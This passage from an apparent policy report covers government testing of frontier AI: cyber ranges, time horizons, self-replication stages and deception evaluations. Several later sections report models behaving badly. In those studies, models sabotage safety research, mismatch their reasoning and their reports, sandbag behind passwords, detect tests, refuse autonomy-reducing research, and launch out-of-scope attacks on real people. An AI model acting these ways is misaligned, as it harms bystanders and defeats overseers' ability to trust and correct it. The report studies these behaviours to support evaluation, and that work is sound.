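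The institute also estimates time horizons, the length of cyber task that models can complete at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the horizon rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, at an 80% success rate. The new estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason step by step before answering, so the later starting point may explain some of the difference.

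The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out, and METR's results on software tasks imply a similar 4.2 months. The task lengths are less certain, because UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. With only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The longest takes an expert 12 hours. UK AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

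The ranges were harder for models to complete. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute published a study of seven models on two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, and no model had completed either by then. The table shows later results.

| Reported | Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
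| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

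Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. On The Last Ones, the first version of Mythos Preview succeeded three times in ten, which is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%. The newer version succeeded six times, which is compatible with 26% to 88%, so chance could explain the difference. The average number of steps completed is more informative. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, and the first version had got stuck there, so the improvement was probably real. Both versions had the same name, which is a reason for governments to record exactly which version they tested.

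Zero Energy is UK AISI's hardest range. The institute spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks and automated security software. The designers did not plan a route through it. Models start without login details and must gain administrative control of the research network.

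The results in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) came after the institute had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations until about the start of October because agents in a July test had acted against real people. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to complete the attack, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts mean, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is above 78%. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes count only the runs that finished.

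UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI released it. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capability "Critical", and the institute concluded that its own results supported that rating. The government therefore had its own evidence for the developer's claim, though an independent test would be more useful if a developer claimed that its model posed no danger. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the cyber range to hold for much longer.

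### Models that nobody can recall

If a closed model does alarmingly well in these tests, its developer can add filters, restrict who uses it or withdraw it. These measures don't work for an open-weight model once the weights are published, because anyone can download a copy, remove the safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor it. A government that wants its results to affect the release therefore has to finish testing before then.

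UK AISI measures how long open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones. The gap was 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025, and 4 to 7 months by July 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On the puzzles it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on the ranges it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the puzzles five months after that model's release, but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. UK AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than puzzles. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be smaller.

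The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts would help little if the model always got stuck at the same step.

CAISI reached a similar view of GLM-5.2, judging it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a gap of about six months, but the comparison covers general ability as well as hacking.

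The British and American centres, UK AISI and CAISI, together tested the next leading open-weight model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched it as an online service on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. The centres reported their results on 23 July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the benchmark's highest stage. It attempted all of the attacks despite its safeguards.

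The two governments tested the model before its weights were public and found that it could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network. Moonshot then published the weights, according to TechInformed. Neither government could realistically have stopped a company in Beijing from doing so, but they could still use their results to warn defenders.

In August, Z.ai voluntarily held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said it would use the time to strengthen its safeguards. Users can remove safeguards from an open-weight model, so the delay probably helped more by giving defenders extra time.

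Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges with stronger security, though neither model completed the hardest range. The gap between open and closed models has stayed at roughly its July level while both have improved. If the gap holds, someone will publish an open-weight model in the first half of 2027 that can do what GPT-6 Astra did on Zero Energy, though this prediction is extrapolated from only a few models. A regime that tests only closed models before release would do nothing to prevent its publication.

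### What the ranges say about defended networks

The Mythos Preview results left reasonable doubt about whether models could break into a well-run organisation. UK AISI said it could not be sure, because its ranges lacked the defences such an organisation would have. Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe, as Epoch AI, a research organisation, noted in its review of the public evidence. But that argument holds only if attackers could use the model freely. UK AISI measured these models with their cyber safeguards off, and nobody could download their weights.

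Evidence from real attacks gives the sceptics more support. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but added that none of the weaknesses were new, that the attacks were noisy and easy to detect, and that standard good practice would have prevented nearly all of them (*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin, 2026). The Decoder reported that in July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fought off an attempt by OpenAI models to break into its systems, though this took real effort.

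Zero Energy is the best evidence on the other side. It followed much of the good practice that the NCSC recommends, yet two models still broke in on every completed run. They went beyond known tricks by forming hypotheses about how the defences worked, running experiments and building their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The result shows that models can do more than follow a route that the designers planted.

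*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) also describes serious limits to the result. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to alarms. The testers had switched off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so they skipped part of the intended attack.

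The most important limitation is that nobody was responding to the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team time to notice the attack and stop it. Many organisations have no such team at night, and some have none at all. The test could also understate the danger, since better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding it might improve the results. UK AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

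The NCSC's reassuring findings are mostly about what criminals were using in autumn 2026, often cheap open-weight models. They are weak evidence of what criminals could do with a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The agency responded more urgently to Zero Energy in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). On present evidence, a government should assume that the best models can break into a fairly well-secured, unmonitored small network. Whether they could do so against active defenders is unknown. UK AISI says it plans to build ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response to find out.

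### Defenders need the same results

A model that can find a flaw in a program can help the program's maker fix it. The Linux kernel project, whose software runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month this autumn. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, cited this as evidence that AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff had frontier models look for faulty settings in the institute's own research platform. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself, which is one reason not to treat published weights purely as a danger.

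Attackers may still gain more from AI than defenders do in the short term. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that autonomous defensive systems are not mature enough to rely on. An attacker loses little if a model crashes the target, but a hospital could put patients at risk if its defensive AI wrongly shuts down its network. Even a correct fix doesn't protect a system until someone installs it.

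These differences affect who should receive a test's results. Governments can publish the overall scores, which give organisations reason to prepare without showing attackers how to do anything. Details of an unfixed flaw should go first to whoever can repair it, and stay secret until it is fixed. There is also a good case for giving defenders of important systems early access to the model itself, since the months before an open-weight equivalent appears may be their best chance to find weaknesses in those systems.

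A national cyber agency is well placed to handle software flaws found in testing, since it can judge the evidence and knows whom to warn. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and in the United States the NSA decides which models cross the threshold in the classified cyber benchmark. Agencies that break into foreign networks have a reason to keep some flaws unfixed. If they alone hold the results, outsiders can't tell whether the government is using a dangerous finding to protect people or saving it for its own operations. A testing body with no hacking mission, such as UK AISI, should therefore have the results too, and a duty to make sure the software's maker hears about the flaw.

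## Measuring autonomy

For testing purposes, autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for about 15 hours without help to break into UK AISI's hardest cyber range, which is evidence of autonomy as well as hacking skill. Autonomy tests measure this ability, not the model's propensity to use it, so a high score doesn't mean the model would do the same thing unprompted.

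### How to estimate a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which METR usually reports at a 50% success rate. METR starts with self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a financial simulation run 30 times faster takes about eight hours.

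METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that limits the effect of one very slow person. The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours. Next, the model attempts every task several times (METR now uses six), and evaluators fit a curve to its success rate:

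p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The curve is a straight line when evaluators plot the logarithm of the odds against the logarithm of task length. The odds are therefore even at the midpoint between 1 and 16 on that scale, so the model's 50% horizon is √(1 × 16) = 4 hours, and β is 1. With real data, evaluators fit the curve to all the tasks at once and give less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

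A 4-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The thousand or so runs could in theory finish in a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks and staff have to check for cheating. Testers who get less than a week with a model can't do the evaluation properly.

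### METR's results

In March 2025, frontier models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that METR now estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold under the earlier trend. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

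The growth rate of time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizon of any one model. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

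Changing the tasks changes the estimated trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that after METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 and GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. Equal steps on METR's graph also may not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

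Progress is also becoming harder to measure because models have improved most at the tasks that are easy to score. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but they can't easily do this for a skill such as choosing a research direction. METR has added some tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do report improvement on hard-to-score tasks, but the amount is difficult to measure because human judges are slow and can disagree.

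In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that METR-style time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He estimated horizons at 80% success from models' general capability scores and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on research inside their own companies. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because they depend on converting between different measures, but a large gap is plausible. METR times people who are new to a task, and Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make repairs to METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. A government shouldn't read a 27-hour horizon as three days' work by an experienced employee.

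### What a 50% success rate leaves out

A 50% success rate is an average that hides differences between tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Finding out whether a model can do a particular dangerous task therefore requires testing it on that task or a very similar one.

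The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate that evaluators choose. METR (2026) gives the task length for any success rate p as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For the model in the example, with h = 4 hours and β = 1, the 80% horizon is 1 hour and the 99% horizon is about 2½ minutes. In METR's original data, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of the 50% ones. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 5 hours.

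Neither the 50% nor the 80% horizon suits every danger. A model that had to complete ten tasks in a row without a mistake would succeed about once in a thousand attempts at 50% reliability per task, and about once in nine at 80%. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only a low success rate, and the model in the example has a 5% horizon of 76 hours. A government should therefore ask for the whole curve of success rate against task length. The ends of the curve are the least certain part, however, because they depend on its assumed shape, and a few broken tasks would badly distort a 99% horizon.

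### When the tasks outlast the people

METR's tasks have the same problem as UK AISI's cyber tasks. The best models solve nearly all of them, so the error bars are very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The harder tasks behind the 27-hour figure raise that limit, but the same problem will return as models improve.

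Testing models on longer tasks also requires timing people for longer. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had usable human times for only five and relied on estimates for the others. On long, difficult tasks, many people fail or give up, and METR's average leaves out their attempts. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raised models' horizons by 28–47%, because the tasks then counted as longer.

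Timing enough people on long tasks would be expensive. Suppose an institute wants two successful attempts at each of 50 new tasks that take 32 hours. That is 3,200 hours of skilled work if every attempt succeeds. In one large part of METR's original data, about half of the attempts succeeded (286 of 558), and at that rate the institute would need up to about 6,200 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, the work would cost up to about $930,000, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

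The institute would also have to keep pace with the models. At the growth rate METR currently reports, time horizons triple in six months and would pass 167 hours, a working month, around September 2027. Timing a person on a one-month task takes at least a month. Beyond that point, human timing seems unlikely to keep up, and evaluators will probably have to rely more on tests of particular skills and on evidence from real projects.

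### Self-replication in parts

UK AISI published RepliBench in April 2025. Testers can't safely ask a model to spread across the internet, so RepliBench splits self-replication into stages and tests each one separately. The model has to obtain money and computing power, get hold of its own weights, copy itself onto new computers, and remain on them. The tasks include passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

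The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, according to UK AISI's trends report. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. They were good at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep their access.

An average of 60% makes self-replication look closer than it was. If a model had an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. If it could never keep its access to a new machine, it would always fail, however good it was at raising money. A real attempt would also have to go undetected from start to finish, which separate tests don't measure. But a human accomplice could take over the stage the model found hardest. The score for each stage is therefore more useful than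 the average.

As of late 2025, the institute had seen no model try to replicate unprompted. Its public index lists no newer post on RepliBench, so the 60% figure describes models more than a year old. The late-stage failures should not be reassuring now. GPT-5, one of the leading models of summer 2025, had a time horizon of just over two hours.

### Tests of AI research ability

Governments want to know how well AI can do AI research because automating this research could leave them less time to respond to other risks from AI. If models greatly speed up the development of their successors, a new model may arrive before testers have finished with the current one. Much of this development would happen inside companies, using unreleased models. UK AISI includes simplified AI research tasks in its autonomy tests, and in 2024 it paid Epoch AI to ask researchers how to evaluate models' ability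 to do AI research.

An early test, METR's RE-Bench, consists of seven open-ended machine learning problems that each take an expert about eight hours. Those are now short tasks for the best models. The model also works alone, so the test doesn't measure how much it helps a researcher. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot trial that tries to measure that help directly. METR randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

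That figure compares two AI models, so the speed-up over working without AI could be larger. But speeding up some tasks doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same amount. If such tasks take up half of a project's time and the rest goes no faster, a 1.8-fold speed-up on them makes the project only about 1.3 times as fast. Researchers may spend the other half waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try next.

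Evaluators need to look inside a company to measure the overall effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most serious public attempt. Newsroom America summarised its finding as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

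The result matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company crosses it when overall capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. To settle such a disagreement, a government needs access to the company's records and staff as well as its models.

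### Who should build the long tasks

A state institute that left time horizons to METR might have no estimate when its government has to make a release decision. METR measures them well, but it has limited capacity and doesn't promise to cover every important model. Its results page has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models with no estimate.

Building a complete set of long tasks alone would be wasteful for most countries, because timing people on the tasks is expensive. Institutes already share much of the method. UK AISI borrowed METR's approach for its cyber tasks, and METR moved its evaluations to UK AISI's Inspect software in January 2026. Institutes also need to agree on the set-up, since GPT-4o and o3 did slightly but significantly better on METR's old software than on Inspect. An institute can also buy ideas from outside, as UK AISI did in November 2024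 when it offered a bounty for new evaluations.

The ten members of the International Network could split the work. If each wrote and timed five long tasks, they would have 50 between them, and the human timings would cost each member roughly $90,000 on the assumptions above. But a leak from one institute would spoil the shared tasks for all of them, so each institute should also keep a few tasks that it never shares. If a model did much better on the shared tasks than on private ones of similar difficulty, the institute would have reason to suspect a leak.

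## Testing for deception when the model may know it is being tested

Capability tests depend on the model trying to do well, and propensity tests depend on it behaving as it would outside the test. If a model could tell when it was being tested, it might hide skills in capability tests and bad behaviour in propensity tests, and testers would see nothing wrong in the scores.

### Four behaviours and how to test for them

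People use "deception" for at least four behaviours, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

The simplest sign of deception is a false statement, but a model that gives the wrong date for a battle may simply have learned the wrong date. Testers therefore compare what the model says it did with what it actually did. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous peralice (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had described some of its programming solutions using numbers that differed from those in its code, and that the differences materially changed what the solutions did. The code proves that the descriptions were false, but it doesn't show why the model gave them.

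In strategic deception, a model misleads someone to help it reach a goal. Testers look for this by building a scenario with a temptation, such as a chance to spoil work unnoticed, and then changing one feature at a time. If the model misleads people only when it would gain something, it is less likely to be making a simple mistake.

To test for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, testers need to give the model an incentive to do badly. They might place a memo among the model's files stating that the developer will remove any skill it scores well on, then compare its scores with and without the memo. A much lower score with the memo would be a warning sign. But this comparison would miss a model that underperformed on every test of dangerous skills, with or without the memo.

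Finally, a model may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. Testers can check this with matched pairs, two versions of a scenario that differ only in how much they look like a test. peralice gave models a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut, with and without a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The older Fable 5.1 took it in 57% and 53%. A tester who ran only the version with the sentence would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate almost fivefold. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The sentence may also have reminded the models to behave, so a better pair would vary how realistic the setting is without mentioning behaviour.

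### Would a model sabotage safety research?

UK AISI runs alignment evaluations, which test whether a model reliably follows the goals and limits people give it. One series concerns an AI company that uses its own model as a research assistant. The model could secretly sabotage work meant to make its successors safer.

The institute reported its first results in November 2025, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. They used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which a second model plays the user and makes up the result of every command the tested model runs. UK AISI added scaffolding that imitated Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, being used inside the company.

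Each scenario specified a purpose for the research, a method, whether the tested model was itself under study (and so might be replaced), and whether it worked alone or with a user. For example, the model might have to write training data to make an AI less inclined to preserve itself, which it could do badly on purpose. A language model graded the transcripts and flagged a few as possible sabotage. Staff read a sample of the flagged transcripts and judged each one a false alarm.

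In the tests, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with research that would reduce a model's autonomy or contribute to their own training. The threat of replacement made no overall difference. Open refusals are inconvenient but not deceptive, because the researcher knows that the work is not done. Sonnet 4.5 also refused outside the tests, when a member of staff asked for help formatting the descriptions of these same scenarios.

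In April 2026, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported on a larger set of 297 scenarios. The institute tested early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It again found no unprompted sabotage, and the two newest models almost never refused. The scenarios are variations on a few elements, so they provide weaker evidence than 297 independent trials would. With independent trials, the result would put the rate of sabotage in such situations below about 1%.

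In a new "continuation" test, the testers gave each model a history of sabotage already in progress. Another model had written this history, but the testers presented it as the tested model's own work. A trustworthy model would report or repair the damage. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

The testers also compared the model's written reasoning with what it told the user. When Mythos Preview continued from a history that included reasoning about sabotage, the two did not match in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI did not know why. This comes much closer to deceiving an overseer than anything in the 2025 results, though the testers had supplied the intention to sabotage. The situation is artificial but possible, since one AI model may take over work that another has begun.

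### Did the models recognise the tests?

To check how realistic their simulation was, Souly and colleagues took records of their coworkers using Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and ran the same tasks through the simulation. Then they showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which came from a test. The most accurate model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The simulated environment therefore contained few clues that it was a test.

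The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests, mainly because the work in them was so sensitive, and better software can't fix that. This may not matter much if equally sensitive real work makes a model just as suspicious, since its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide to its behaviour in real use.

UK AISI also counted how often models raised the possibility of a test without being asked. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and the early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but UK AISI could not see its reasoning, so this result is nearly meaningless. By April 2026, all four models in the new round of tests could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when the testers asked them to.

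Counting how often a model suspects it is being tested is difficult, because the model that runs the scenario can rewind the conversation and try another approach if the tested model becomes suspicious. The final version is the least likely to contain suspicion, so Souly and colleagues report the final version, the average over all versions, and whether suspicion appeared in any of them.

### Looking for a hidden skill

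To find out whether a sandbagging detector works, testers need models that they know are sandbagging. UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic made some for a game in which the aim was to find them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a "red team" trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The rules required the password to raise the score by at least 10 percentage points, which proved that the models had the skill. The other three did not sandbag, though the red team could give them harmless quirks to confuse the search.

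A "blue team" of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging. In a practice game with five simpler models, it missed only one sandbagger. In the final game, it spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' activations, but classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

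The AI Security Institute counts ten detection methods in the study, some of which the researchers tried only after they knew which models were sandbagging. The most useful method was to train the model briefly on correct answers to the test. A single worked example was enough to bring out the sandbaggers' full performance. The training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This ambiguity is acceptable in a test of weapons or hacking skill, because a government needs to know what the model can do more than why its first score was low.

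Testers can use that remedy only if they have permission to fine-tune the model and correct answers to train it on. Taylor and colleagues warn that their password-trained models may be unusually easy to restore, so the remedy might work less well on a model that underperformed in pursuit of its own goal. But the password-trained models had no need to reason about sandbagging, so their reasoning didn't reveal it. A model that had to plan its underperformance might be easier to catch.

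False alarms are a serious problem if sandbagging is rare. Suppose that 10% of models sandbag, and that a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the models that don't sandbag. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 80 of the 100 that sandbag and 45 of the 900 that don't. Of the 125 flagged models, 80, or 64%, would be sandbagging.

If only 1% of models sandbag, about 14% of the same detector's alarms are correct. A second detector of equal quality would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If 10% of models sandbag, as originally assumed, about 97% of the models flagged by both detectors would be sandbagging. The second detector would add much less if the same quirk could fool both.

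Nobody can yet put real numbers into this calculation. Taylor and colleagues state that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detector's error rates, and the share of frontier models that sandbag is unknown. An institute that gets a positive result should train the model on correct answers and test it again before it accuses anyone.

### Attacks that nobody asked for

UK AISI has more evidence about models breaking the limits of a task, including its September 2026 simulations with GPT-6 Astra. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) gives figures for eight models in 100 simulated scenarios.

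In each scenario, the testers gave the model a hacking exercise with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. They recorded an attack when the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, such as a volunteer who maintains public software.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
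| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons for a model's behavior matter as much as how often it attacks. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it could deliver one in an easier setting.

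GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its commands were fabricated. It might act differently on the real internet, although the attacks were against its instructions either way. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. The two findings can both be right, since OpenAI was summarising a range of tests and UK AISI was measuring one kind of temptation.

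The October study also replayed a case from July, when Mythos 5 attacked real people during a UK AISI cyber test while describing them as simulated. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it. On long tasks, software regularly replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the target was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the target.

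After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope, but with all 16 additions it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate of attack could be from about 3% to 31%. Developers and users normally give such orders in the main instructions rather than in a summary, so the model might have obeyed a normal order more reliably.

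Other models behaved like Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the replay, all but Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. Asking a model whether an action is wrong is therefore a poor test of whether it will take that action in the middle of a long task. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often.

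Järviniemi and colleagues call Mythos 5's behaviour a form of "motivated reasoning". For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the software project had a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. A wish to finish the task might explain them, but the researchers had little information about the model's training and present this as a hypothesis.

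### What a clean result is worth

In the 100-scenario study, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs. When the testers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it described a test of alignment in 45% of its answers. Newer Claude models showed much more awareness of being tested, which makes their good results harder to interpret.

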